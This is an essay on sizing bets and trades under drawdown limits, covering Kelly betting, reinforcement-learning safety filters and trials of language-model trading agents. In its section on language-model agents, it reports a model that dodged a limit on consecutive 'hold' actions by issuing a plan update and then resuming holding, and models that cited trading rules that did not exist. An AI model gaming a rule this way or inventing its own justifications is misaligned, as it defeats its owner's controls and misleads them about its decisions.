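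For a bet that wins the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, an agent that stakes a share f of its account has an expected log growth of

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per round. This is highest at f = 2p − 1. For the good strategy in the previous section, which wins 55% of the time, the Kelly stake is 10% of the account, and the account grows by about 0.5% per round. As Busseti and colleagues note, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of someone who always stakes a different share goes to infinity with probability 1. Maximising expected wealth instead would mean staking the whole account every time, with almost certain ruin. But *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions that the Kelly criterion does not suit every investor, even in the long run.

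Kelly betting can produce very large drawdowns. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, consider a bet that gains 15% with probability 95% and loses 95% otherwise. The Kelly position is two-thirds of the account, which gives an expected maximum drawdown of about 90%. Keeping the expected maximum drawdown to 20% would require a position of only about 10% of the account.

The same example shows the danger of relying on the mean and variance. A common approximation of the Kelly position divides the average return by the average squared return, which gives too little weight to the rare loss of 95%. The result here is a position of 143% of the account. Even when cut to 100%, this position shrinks the account by 1.7% per round on average, while the true Kelly position makes it grow by 4%.

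Overestimating the profit has a similar effect. For small bets, staking k times the Kelly amount gives about k(2 − k) times the Kelly growth rate, so growth is zero at twice the Kelly stake and negative beyond it. In the earlier example, the strategy picked from 100 candidates had a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.19, which fell to about 0.05 after correction. An agent that used the uncorrected figure would bet nearly four times the Kelly amount and lose money in the long run, even though the strategy is profitable.

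Many investors therefore use fractional Kelly, which means betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the fraction

s² / (s² + τ²),

where s² measures how much true profitability varies between strategies and τ² is the variance of the estimation error. If daily Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and a 250-day record has a standard error of 0.063, the agent should bet about 18% of the Kelly amount. This is the same as betting full Kelly on an estimate shrunk towards zero, so an agent that has already shrunk its estimate should not apply the fraction as well.

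This fraction corrects for uncertainty about profit but takes no account of the owner's loss limit.

### Limits that hold with a stated probability

Busseti and colleagues add the loss limit directly by requiring the average of R^(−λ) to be at most 1, where R is the factor by which one round multiplies the account. The chance of ever falling below a share α of starting wealth is then less than α^λ. The proof follows that of Lundberg's inequality, with wealth^(−λ) as the danger score. If starting wealth is 1, the score starts at 1 and its expected value never rises. If the agent stops when its wealth first falls below α, the score is then above α^(−λ), so the probability of such a fall must be less than α^λ.

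Allowing a 10% chance of falling below 70% of starting wealth gives λ = ln 0.1 / ln 0.7, or about 6.46. The agent then maximises expected log growth subject to the condition on R^(−λ). Standard software can solve this convex problem quickly.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on two examples, simulating 10,000 runs of 100 rounds for each bet. The first example has 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, some of them extreme. The second has returns drawn from a mixture of two lognormal distributions. The table shows log growth per round and the chance of falling below 70% of starting wealth.

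| Method | Growth, 100 outcomes | Chance of fall | Growth, lognormal mixture | Chance of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0.062 | 40% | 0.077 | 57% |
| Constrained, λ = 6.46 | 0.043 | 7.3% | 0.039 | 8.0% |
| Constrained, λ adjusted to a 10% chance | 0.047 | 9.9% | 0.043 | 10.1% |
| Fractional Kelly with a 10% chance | about 0.035 | 10% | about 0.043 | 10% |

In the first example, wealth grows about a third faster under the constrained method than under fractional Kelly at the same risk. Full Kelly puts much of the money on one bet and fractional Kelly keeps the same proportions, while the constrained method spreads the money more widely. In the lognormal example, scaling down every full Kelly bet works about as well as the constrained method. For a single bet with only two outcomes, the constrained bet is always a fractional Kelly bet. *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive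 Outcomes* (2026) finds something similar for bets such as which horse will win a race. If the odds include a bookmaker's margin and full Kelly leaves some outcomes unbacked, the constraint changes how much to bet on each outcome but not which outcomes to back.

Both tests assume that the agent knows the distribution or can draw a million samples from it. A learning agent knows much less. As with Lundberg's inequality, it can still use the bound while it updates its beliefs and changes its bets, provided that every round meets the condition given what it knows so far. The 10% is then an average over the agent's initial beliefs and is only as reliable as those beliefs.

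The owner in the running example allows a 1% chance of falling below 80% of the starting value, so λ is 20.6. If trading is continuous and the average return and volatility are constant, the bound is exact, and an agent that bets a fraction k of the Kelly amount has λ = 2/k − 1.

| Fraction of Kelly | λ | Chance of ever falling below 80% of the start | Growth compared with full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
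| 100% | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 51% | 75% |
| 25% | 7 | 21% | 44% |
| 9% | 20.6 | 1% | 18% |

Half Kelly, which many investors consider prudent, would therefore be far too risky for this owner. For the strategy that wins 55% of the time, the 1% limit allows a stake of about 0.93% of the account.

The condition also rules out exploratory bets with zero or negative expected profit, whatever their size and however much the agent would learn from them. To allow such bets, the owner could set aside 2 of the account's 100 for them and apply the condition to the other 98, still with a floor of 80. The permitted stake on the good strategy then falls from 0.93 to 0.83.

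Busseti and colleagues measure drawdown from starting wealth, so their bound does not limit falls from later peaks. To limit drawdown from the peak with a chosen probability, an owner can apply the cushion rule using a loss that is rarely exceeded instead of the worst possible loss. Suppose the limit must hold for 250 days with probability 99%. The agent then uses a loss that it has at most a 1 in 25,000 chance of exceeding on any day. The chance of exceeding that loss at least once in 250 days is at most 250/25,000, or 1%, and if it is never exceeded, the cushion rule keeps the drawdown within the limit. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) proposes a similar value-at-risk cap for Kelly bets, because expected log growth is minus infinity at any position size if losses are unbounded.

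The maximum position depends heavily on the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose a strategy's daily loss before income, as a percentage of the position, has a mean of 1. If the loss follows an exponential distribution, the level exceeded on 1 day in 25,000 is 10%, and a cushion of 15 allows a position of 148. If it follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, that level is 19.5% and the position is 77. The agent can't determine which figure to use from a year of data, because such a day is expected only about once in a century of trading.

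### Learning near the floor

A cushion-based agent can stay within its limit and still become almost unable to stake anything. Suppose the floor is fixed at 80 and the agent stakes half its cushion each round on the strategy that wins 55% of the time. A win multiplies the cushion by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so over many rounds it typically shrinks by about 8.5% a round. After 50 rounds, a cushion of 20 has typically fallen to about 0.2, and the agent can stake only about 0.1.

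An agent that stakes 10% of its cushion, the Kelly share, does much better. Its first stake is 2, more than twice the 0.93 that the condition on R^(−λ) allows, and it can never reach the floor. However, its cushion has roughly a one in four chance of falling to a quarter of its starting size at some point.

A rising floor makes this slower still. At a new peak, the cushion is only 20% of the account, so a 1% gain on the cushion raises both the account and the peak by 0.2%. With continuous trading, an agent that holds the Kelly share of its cushion therefore grows in the long run at a fifth of the full Kelly rate.

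How much evidence the agent loses depends on what it is trying to learn. If it trades a listed share, it can see the share's return whether it holds 1 or 1,000. But it learns how its own orders move the price only by placing orders of a realistic size. If it funds a private project or an outside manager, it may see results only while its money is invested. Minimum order sizes and fixed fees can also stop the agent from trading. With a minimum order of 5 and a worst return of −25%, it has to stop trading once its cushion is below 1.25.

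This can happen long before the agent knows whether a strategy works. If a strategy wins or loses its stake each round and wins 55% of the time, its average profit takes about 400 rounds to reach two standard errors above zero. A bad start can therefore permanently stop the agent from testing a good strategy, as can happen in the survival bandit when an arm loses its share of the budget.

Interest can rebuild the cushion if the floor stays fixed. An idle account of 81 earning 4% has 84.24 after a year, so its cushion grows from 1 to 4.24. The agent is then much like the one Wu and colleagues study, which waits to explore until it has built up enough safe income. But in the version of the limit that Klass and Nowicki study, past peaks also grow at the interest rate, which raises the floor, so the cushion only reaches 1.04.

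An agent that expects to learn should not use up its cushion early. *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information* (2020) compares an investor that updates its estimates of expected returns with one that keeps its initial estimates. The investor that does not learn puts about 30% of its wealth, the most its limit allows, into the asset that looks best at the start and keeps it there. The learning investor waits at first, always invests less, and when uncertainty is high sometimes buys the asset that initially looked worst. An agent loses little by waiting if prices are public, but one that learns only from its own trades has to take some risk to learn anything.

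### Restart rules

Hsieh (2023) observes that the cushion rule behaves like a stop-loss order near the limit, because the agent sells most of its position and misses any recovery. He proposes letting the agent start again by resetting the recorded drawdown to zero when it comes within a set distance of the limit. The current value becomes the new peak, and the agent trades again with a smaller multiple. The table shows results from January 2020 to September 2022 for a world-stock fund with a 10% limit and for Bitcoin with a 20% limit.

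| | Buy and hold | Cushion rule | Cushion rule with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-stock fund, return | 10.6% | −8.4% | 21.0% |
| World-stock fund, maximum drawdown | 34.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Bitcoin, return | 170.4% | 17.4% | 101.8% |
| Bitcoin, maximum drawdown | 72.1% | 20.0% | 20.18% |

Restarts clearly helped here, and in the Bitcoin test they still helped after trading costs of 0.1%. But both tests cover the early 2020 crash and the quick recovery that followed, which is close to the ideal case for a restart. In a market that kept falling, each restart would have let the agent lose more money.

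The Bitcoin agent's drawdown of 20.18% is a small breach of the 20% limit, but the rule allows much larger ones. An account that starts at 100 and restarts at a drawdown of 18% has 82 left and a new floor of 65.6. A second restart lowers the floor to about 54. Hsieh's reduction in the multiple does not prevent this, because it depends on how much of the trading period has passed rather than on how much the agent has lost. A restart a tenth of the way through the period cuts the multiple by only about 10%, unless the owner adds a further reduction.

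Yang and Zhong (2013), in *Towards optimal portfolio strategy to control maximum drawdown*, measure drawdown from the highest value within a fixed look-back period. Old peaks eventually drop out, which works like a delayed restart. Suppose the limit is 20% and the period is a year. If an account falls from 100 to 82 and stays there, its floor drops from 80 to 65.6 once the last day at 100 is more than a year old. The delay gives the agent time to gather evidence from prices, but the owner's total loss can still exceed 20%.

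An owner who wants restarts without raising the total limit has to accept smaller positions from the start. Two stages with a limit of 10.6% each allow a combined fall of 20%, because 0.894² = 0.8. The agent starts with a floor of 89.4, and if it reaches that floor, it gets a second cushion of about 9.4. The first cushion is 10.6 instead of 20, so the largest positions are only about half as big. The owner can also make the second stage depend on results from a simulated account, so that the agent does not put new money into the same losing strategy.

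## Building the limit into a learning agent

The cushion rule gives the largest position an agent may hold, but many trading agents choose their positions with a policy learned from rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each action and gradually adjusts its policy to earn more reward. An owner can put a loss limit in five places in this process.

| Place | What it guarantees | During training | In deployment |
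|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | No limit | No | No |
| Multiplier on an average constraint | An average limit, if training converges | No | Only in markets like those in training |
| Expected shortfall as the objective | No limit, though the worst losses usually shrink | No | No |
| Remaining budget in the state | An every-path limit, if losses have a known bound | Only if code blocks unsafe actions | Yes, if training succeeded |
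| Filter on each order | An every-path limit, if losses have a known bound | Yes | Yes |

Most training uses past prices or a simulator, where a breach loses no real money. The training column matters when an agent keeps learning with real money. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Forecasting* that every exploratory trade in a live prediction market spends real capital, which makes large-scale training there infeasible.

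### A penalty in the reward

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained an agent to trade 30 Nasdaq stocks. Its daily reward was

0.0001 × (change in wealth / starting wealth) − 0.1 × D²,

where D is the drawdown from the account's peak. From 2019 to 2023 the agent returned 190%, with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%. Buying equal amounts of the same stocks and holding them returned 244%, with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. So the agent with the drawdown penalty earned less and also had the larger drawdown.

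The weights may be part of the problem. Under the printed formula, a 1% gain adds 0.000001 to the reward, while each day at a 10% drawdown subtracts 0.001, a thousand times as much. An agent trained on that reward should hardly trade. If the software measured gains in dollars on a $1 million account, a 1% gain would add 1, and the daily penalty would be a thousandth of that, too small to matter.

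The agent also cannot calculate the drawdown on which the penalty depends. It observes its cash, its holdings and current prices, which are enough to calculate the account's current value but not its past peak. The same observations can therefore occur with a drawdown of zero or of 30%.

In *PPO-HRAP*, Duong and Huynh (2026) give their agent the drawdown as an input. They tested several rewards on an S&P 500 fund from 2020 to 2022, when simply holding the fund produced a drawdown of 34.1%. A fixed penalty on the level of drawdown cut this to 9.5%, but the agent earned only 5.9% in three years. Their own method, which penalises only increases in drawdown and does so more heavily when markets are volatile, returned 27.6% with a drawdown of 18.5%. Penalising increases has an advantage near a floor, because an agent that moves to cash incurs no further penalty. A penalty on the level continues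 until the account recovers, which gives the agent a reason to gamble.

Part of the improvement comes from a fixed rule rather than from learning. The position is a weighted average of the learned policy's choice (40%) and a target based on market trend and volatility (60%). In a calm, rising market the target is fully invested, so the fund makes up at least 20% of the account even if the policy chooses the largest possible short position. The agent therefore cannot move entirely to cash in such a market, however close it is to a loss limit.

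### A constraint met on average

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the owner set the limit and adjusts the penalty automatically. The agent maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

where d is the permitted average cost. After each batch of training runs, the algorithm adds a multiple of (measured cost − d) to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero. This λ is a Lagrange multiplier. If the cost is 1 for a run that breaches the floor and 0 for any other run, the average cost is the probability of a breach, so d = 0.01 expresses a 1% limit.

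In the earlier example, strategy X earns 6 and breaches 1.5% of the time, while Y earns 2 and never breaches. The agent prefers X when 6 − 0.015λ is more than 2, so when λ is below about 267. While it trades X, breaches exceed the limit and λ rises. Once λ passes 267, the agent switches to Y, breaches stop and λ falls. Over a long training run it spends two-thirds of the time on X and one-third on Y, so it breaches 1% of the time on average. But if training stops while the agent is using X, the owner gets an agent that breaches 1.5% of the time. An agent that chose X at random with probability two-thirds, and Y otherwise, would meet the limit.

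The method learns from breaches, so it cannot prevent them during training. It also needs many runs, because 1,000 runs at a true breach rate of 1% produce only about 10 breaches, give or take 3. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) makes the related criticism that limits met on average can still be breached during exploration and when market conditions change.

### Training on the worst cases

Zhang's own system hedges a portfolio of S&P 500 and volatility products, and its learner minimises expected shortfall instead of the average loss. For the worst share α of cases, expected shortfall equals the smallest value, over all x, of

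x + E[max(L − x, 0)] / α.

The best x is the value-at-risk. This form contains only an ordinary average, which a learner can estimate from simulated runs. Training starts with the worst 10% of cases and tightens to the worst 2.5%.

With α at 2.5%, only one sample in 40 falls in the tail, so the estimate is noisy. To reduce this noise, the system draws more samples from the tail and reweights them. These samples come from a neural network's estimate of the loss distribution, so they add no information about the market. Zhang's error bound for the estimate assumes that losses have a maximum and grows in proportion to it.

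Minimising expected shortfall does not guarantee that it stays within budget, since the best policy the learner finds could still have an expected shortfall of 30 when the budget is 20. A cap is more useful, because if the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at most 20, the chance of losing more than 20 is at most 1%. To enforce a cap, the owner needs a multiplier or some other method.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

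The state is the information an agent uses to choose its next action. For the agent to respect a limit on total losses, the state must include how much of the loss budget is left. In the earlier toy problem with a damage limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times, which an agent can do only if it keeps count.

If b is the remaining budget and X the next round's profit, the new budget is b + X. The agent then chooses the action that maximises

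expected value of [reward + value of the next state with budget b + X],

considering only actions for which b + X cannot be negative.

Suppose a bet gains 3 or loses 2 with equal probability, the agent may bet in each of two rounds, and it must never lose more than 3 in total. An agent that ignores its results can safely bet only once, because two losses would total 4, so its expected gain is 0.5. An agent that tracks its results can bet in the first round and bet again only if it wins, because after a loss it can lose only 1 more. Its expected gain is 0.75, and it still never breaks the limit.

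The guarantee holds only if each loss has a known bound and some action, such as holding cash, is always safe. An agent that learns by trial which actions overspend the budget will overspend it while learning. A neural network may also choose a forbidden action in a state it rarely saw in training. Code that filters out unsafe actions before the agent chooses solves both problems.

### Filtering each order

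A filter takes the order the agent proposes and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with the closest safe one. Engineers often define "safe" with a control barrier function, which is a quantity h that is zero or more whenever the system is within its limits. The filter requires

h after the round ≥ (1 − a) × h before the round,

for some a between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can then never become negative.

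For a drawdown limit, h can be the cushion. With a = 1, the condition requires only that the worst loss not exceed the cushion, which is Hsieh's exact condition. A smaller a makes the agent reduce its positions earlier. For example, if the cushion is 15, the worst return is −25% and a = 0.5, the agent may lose at most 7.5, so the filter cuts a proposed position of 60 to 30.

According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding a function for which some permitted action always keeps the system safe. Finding such a function is easy for an agent that can sell everything before the next price move, but much harder for one whose positions take days to sell.

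Zhang's system places a filter after the learned policy, in both training and testing. Zhang proves that the account stays in the safe set if shocks outside the model have a known maximum size and the filter leaves enough margin to absorb the largest one. If losses are unbounded, no margin is enough. When no order satisfies every condition, the software relaxes some of them, penalises the agent and logs the event. The system also limits how much an order may differ from the previous one, which could block a large emergency sale.

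In simulated markets, Zhang reports no violations of the hard constraints when the filter could find an order without relaxing them. This is true almost by definition, so it matters more how often the filter had to relax them, which Zhang describes only as rare. The full system had smaller losses than the filter alone in the worst 1% to 3% of cases and similar results in the rest. When Zhang kept the filter but trained the agent on average profit, the hard limits still held, but losses in the worst cases did not consistently shrink. An owner may therefore want both the filter and a training objective aimed at the worst losses, since the filter limits what the agent can do and the objective affects how it behaves within those limits.

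### A filter that estimates the worst return

In *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) built an agent with a filter for maximum drawdown. The agent first learned to imitate a combination of five trading strategies, weighted toward those with higher Sharpe ratios, and then trained on actual returns. The filter checked the agent's orders in both stages. They tested the agent on 30 stocks in each of four markets from January 2024 to September 2025.

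| Market | Agent's return | Agent's maximum drawdown | Buy-and-hold return | Buy-and-hold maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.0% | 18.0% | 30.6% | 15.9% |
| United Kingdom | 64.2% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 17.3% |
| India | 34.1% | 15.2% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Taiwan | 106.8% | 28.4% | 51.4% | 33.8% |

The filter clearly reduced the American agent's maximum drawdown, which rose to 25.9% without it, while the return stayed about the same at 53.0%. It is less clear whether the filter kept the agent within its limit, because the list of settings doesn't include the limit's value. Orra and colleagues separately tested limits from 5% to 20% on the American stocks, and the agent's drawdown in Taiwan would have exceeded all of them.

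Instead of a known worst return, the filter uses an estimate for each stock,

μ − κσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its returns over the last 20 days and κ is 1. If returns are normally distributed, about one day in six is worse than this. The filter has a large safety margin, however, because a is 0.1. The loss at the estimated worst return may be no more than a tenth of the cushion. This is the cushion rule with an assumed worst return of ten times the estimate.

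If returns follow a Student t distribution with a tail index of 3, a common heavy-tailed model, a fall of ten standard deviations happens about once in 19 years of trading, even if the agent knows the true standard deviation. Ten standard deviations would be safe if returns were normal with a constant standard deviation. The estimate from the last 20 days is lowest after a calm period, so the filter permits the largest positions then.

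In this example, an agent that trades one index fund breaks its drawdown limit. The limit is 20% and the account's peak is 100, so the floor is 80. Earlier losses have taken the account to 85, which leaves a cushion of 5.

1. For 20 days the fund alternates between gaining 0.5% and losing 0.5%. The mean is zero and the standard deviation 0.5%, so the estimated worst return is −0.5%.
2. The filter permits an estimated loss of 0.5, a tenth of the cushion. The agent could hold 100 in the fund, so it may invest its whole account of 85.
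3. The fund falls 6% overnight. The account drops to 79.9, a drawdown of 20.1%.

The estimated worst return changes only then, to about −1.7%. The filter's condition requires the drawdown to shrink even at the estimated worst return. Holding cash does not shrink it, so the filter now usually has no order it can approve. Under the cushion rule with a fixed worst return of −25%, the agent could have held only 20 and would have lost 1.2.

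The estimate is more cautious for a portfolio of 30 stocks, because the filter assumes that all of them have their estimated worst returns on the same day. A larger κ or a smaller a would also help, but the result would still depend on the last 20 days. Orra and colleagues acknowledge that their risk model is simplified.

### When the agent is a language model

An agent built on a language model typically trades without further training. It learns by reading news, prices and perhaps a record of its own trades, so all its exploration happens in deployment. Its owner can write a limit in the prompt or enforce it with separate code. A limit in the prompt resembles a penalty, because the model may weigh it against the rest of its input.

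Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe a 21-day market in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for their owners. Before the launch, tests showed how unpredictably the model, an open-weight version of Qwen, treated written instructions:

- In 57% of decisions to sell, the model cited trading rules that did not exist. Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%.
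- When the developers moved a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of decisions that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.
- Numbers meant as loose guidance became firm rules, and agents set to the highest level of trading activity traded less than those set to the middle level.

In the live market, the prompt stated the owner's preferred trade size, while code enforced the maximum. The software that placed trades for the agent could not withdraw funds or change the settings. Enforcing limits in code is much more reliable than stating them in a prompt, but a maximum trade size does not limit total losses. If the maximum is 5% of the starting balance, an agent that makes 12 to 15 decisions an hour can invest everything in under two hours.

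Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in Prediction Arena, a 2026 trial in which six models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models often ignored the prompt's guidance on risk, but the limits in code held, including a cap of 15% of the account in any one market. All six models still lost between 16% and 31%, because the cap applied to each market separately and seven bad bets of 15% are enough to lose an entire account.

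A model may also follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could choose "hold" at most three times in a row. When it reached the limit, it issued a command to update its trading plan and then resumed holding.

Wang and colleagues' own agent, Raven-Agent, uses a language model to forecast events and fixed code to decide what to trade. The code limits the size of each trade, the total invested and the amount at stake on any one event. It also closes positions that have lost too much, and stops opening new ones after a large drawdown. To test these rules, Wang and colleagues applied different trading policies to the same archived forecasts:

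| Policy | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes on every apparently profitable forecast | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stakes in proportion to the apparent advantage | 58 | −55.5% |
| Raven-Agent's checks with equal stakes | 42 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's checks with a quarter of the Kelly bet | 42 | +15.9% |

The second row shows what can happen when an agent makes its largest bets where it is most confident and is wrong. The profit in the last row comes from only 42 trades, so it is weak evidence that the rules make money.

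Halting new positions also does not guarantee a drawdown limit, because open positions can keep losing. In prediction markets, an agent can lose no more on a contract than it paid, so code can enforce a stronger limit that holds on every price path. It does this by keeping the total cost of open contracts, plus fees and past losses, within the starting loss budget. For a drawdown limit, the code can compare the current value of open contracts with the cushion above the drawdown floor before each new purchase.

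The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends putting such controls outside the model's reasoning, but finds that papers rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce them.

### Live trials

Nof1, a start-up, ran the first season of its Alpha Arena contest from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures with leverage, and chose their own position sizes. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which notes that the contest's website showed worse results. Each model's maximum drawdown was at least the figure in the last column, which is the fall to its final balance from $10,000, or from $20,000 for the two models that made money, because both had at one point doubled their money.

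| Model | Final balance | Return | Maximum drawdown, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% | 39% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | 46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | 59% |

Every model would have broken a 20% drawdown limit, including the two that made money. Ross (2025) notes in *Zero alpha* that both had more than doubled their money by 27 October, before losing most of the gain.

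In one of Nof1's published examples, from 20 October, Claude's account was worth $12,296 and held $91,219 of three cryptocurrencies. If the account was at its peak, a 20% limit would have left a cushion of $2,459, which a 2.7% fall in all three would have used up. Claude had planned to sell its Bitcoin if the price fell by about 4%, which would have cost $2,788 on that position alone.

Later trials had similarly poor results. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models trading American technology stocks lost about a third of their money overall in four more two-week Alpha Arena contests, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas, and the median model made money in only two. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks, with returns from +9.9% to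 −15.1%. Jake Nesler, whose simulated account had gained 7%, gave his agent about $30 to use on Kalshi. The Los Angeles Times reports that the agent won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost everything.

These trials are too short to separate skill from luck. When the best model in the first Alpha Arena season had more than doubled its money, Ross simulated traders that bet at random on the same assets with similar borrowing, and about 10% of them did as well. With six independent traders of this kind, the chance that at least one would match the leader is 47%. Even a very good strategy, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2, loses money in about a third of 16-day periods and needs about a year for its average profit to reach two standard errors above zero. Newer models have also replaced those in the trials, so the results may not apply to agents now in use.

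A short trial can show that an agent does not respect a limit, since one breach is enough, but it is much less useful for showing that an agent is safe. The strategy from the first section, which has a one in a thousand chance of disaster each day, would get through a 16-day trial without a disaster 98% of the time.

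## Testing whether a strategy's losses are heavy-tailed

In the earlier example with a cushion of 15, the largest position was 148 for exponential losses and 77 for Pareto losses with the same average. An owner can use the strategy's record to judge which distribution fits better, but the record is often too short to tell, and for some strategies it contains none of the large losses that matter.

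### Four checks on a record of losses

Suppose the agent has traded strategy A for 400 days. Its 21 largest daily losses, as percentages of the position, were:

9.0, 7.2, 6.1, 5.5, 5.2, 5.0, 4.6, 4.3, 4.1, 3.9, 3.7, 3.5, 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4

The owner's quickest check is to plot, for each loss x, the share of days with a loss of at least x, using logarithmic scales on both axes. Pareto losses give a straight line with a slope of −α, because ln P(X > x) = α ln m − α ln x. Light-tailed losses give a curve that bends downwards. Here the slope is about −1.7 between losses of 2.4% and 5%, and about −3.0 between 5% and 9%. The bend suggests a lighter tail than Pareto, but only six losses lie in the steeper part.

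The mean excess is the average amount by which losses above a threshold v exceed that threshold. For exponential losses it is the same at every threshold, while for Pareto losses it equals v/(α − 1), which rises with v. In the example it is 1.85 above a threshold of 2.4%, 1.79 above 3.7% and 1.60 above 5%, which again looks closer to exponential. But this result depends on a single day. If the worst loss had been 12% instead of 9%, the three figures would have been 2.00, 2.09 and 2.20, and the owner would have suspected a heavy tail. Chen and Wang add that the check does not work for losses with an infinite mean.

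The Hill estimator gives a figure for the tail index itself. The owner picks a number k, takes the k largest losses, and uses the next largest, u, as the threshold. The average of ln(loss/u) over the k losses is called γ, and the estimated tail index is 1/γ. With k = 5, the threshold is 5.0 and

γ = (0.588 + 0.365 + 0.199 + 0.095 + 0.039) / 5 = 0.257,

so the tail index is 3.9. If the losses are independent, the standard error of γ is about γ/√k, here 0.115. The 95% interval for γ then runs from 0.03 to 0.48, and the interval for the tail index from 2.1 to 31.

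The table shows the same calculation with more losses. It also shows the loss exceeded on 1 day in 25,000, extrapolated from each fitted power law, which is u(62.5k)^γ for this record. The agent needs this figure to set a drawdown limit that holds over 250 days with probability 99%.

| k | Threshold | Tail index | 95% interval | Loss exceeded on 1 day in 25,000 | Largest position with a cushion of 15 |
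|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 3.9 | 2.1 to 31 | 22% | 68 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.8 | 1.7 to 7.3 | 38% | 40 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 1.4 to 3.5 | 89% | 17 |

All three values of k fall within Chen and Wang's rough guide of 1% to 5% of the record. The curve of the estimate against k is never flat here, so the usual method of reading off the tail index where it flattens does not work. Statisticians call the worst cases "Hill horror plots", a name that *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) uses for distributions whose tails settle into a power law only slowly.

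The Hill estimator assumes a power law, so it will produce a tail index from any data, including exponential losses. For exponential losses, the estimate keeps rising with the threshold, as it does in the table.

A generalised Pareto distribution avoids this assumption. It describes the excess y over a high threshold by

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The generalized Pareto distribution suits this test because, for a very wide range of loss distributions, the excesses over a threshold follow it more closely as the threshold rises. If its shape parameter ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. Fitting the distribution to the 20 losses above 2.4% by probability-weighted moments gives ξ = −0.02 and a scale parameter β of 1.9. The fitted tail is almost exactly exponential, and the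 loss exceeded on 1 day in 25,000 is estimated at 15%, for a position of 100. However, ξ has a standard error of about 0.26, so a tail index slightly above 2 is within the margin of error.

An owner with 400 days of data could therefore justify any position from 17 to 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many large losses, so more data narrows this range slowly. A more sensible approach is to start from what researchers have measured for similar assets over decades, and to use the strategy's own record only to tighten the limit.

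Real losses also come in bunches, so 20 large losses from two bad months contain less information than 20 independent ones, and the intervals in the table would be too narrow. Changes in volatility can also distort estimates of the tail index. In *Time-Varying Tails*, Li and Peng (2026) simulated losses with a constant tail index of 4 and briefly doubled their scale. A common type of moving estimate, which sets a separate threshold for each date, then gave a tail index of nearly 7, so the tail seemed to get lighter just as losses doubled. Li and Peng's own estimate, which applies one threshold to all the losses in each moving window, stayed close to 4.

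### Measured tail indices

Most estimates of the tail index for shares are around 3. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) reports that this figure recurs across markets and sampling frequencies, and that economists call it the universal cubic law. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives a Hill estimate of 2.52 for the S&P 500. Li and Peng estimated an overall tail index of about 3.3 for S&P 500 losses, using 9,179 daily observations from January 1990 to June 2026. Their estimate moves between 2.4 and 4.5 over time, but they could not reject the hypothesis that the tail index is constant.

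An agent that used only recent data would get a much less steady estimate. Li and Peng also applied the plain Hill estimator to the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window, and the estimated tail index ranged from 4.2 in the mid-2000s to 1.3 in 2020. An owner who relied on these estimates would have set loose limits before the 2008 crisis and concluded in 2020 that even the variance was infinite.

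Part of the heavy tail comes from alternating calm and turbulent periods. When Li and Peng divided each loss by a forecast of that day's volatility, the tail index rose to between 3.2 and 7.1. An agent that shrinks its positions when volatility rises should therefore face somewhat lighter tails, if its forecasts adjust quickly enough. In the 2008–2009 crisis, losses exceeded a fixed 99% value-at-risk on 10.7% of days. Updating the threshold and the tail index over time cut this to 4.8%, still almost five times the intended 1%. The updated value-at-risk moved mostly because of the threshold, which follows volatility, and little because of the tail index.

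Some emerging-market exchange rates may have infinite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) cites work from 2013 in which the confidence intervals for their tail indices include values below 2, where the variance is infinite. If the variance is infinite, Roy's safety-first rule and any limit on the average squared loss are useless. The same paper points out that errors in risk forecasts can inherit the heavy tail of the returns, which makes it harder to tell which of two risk models is better.

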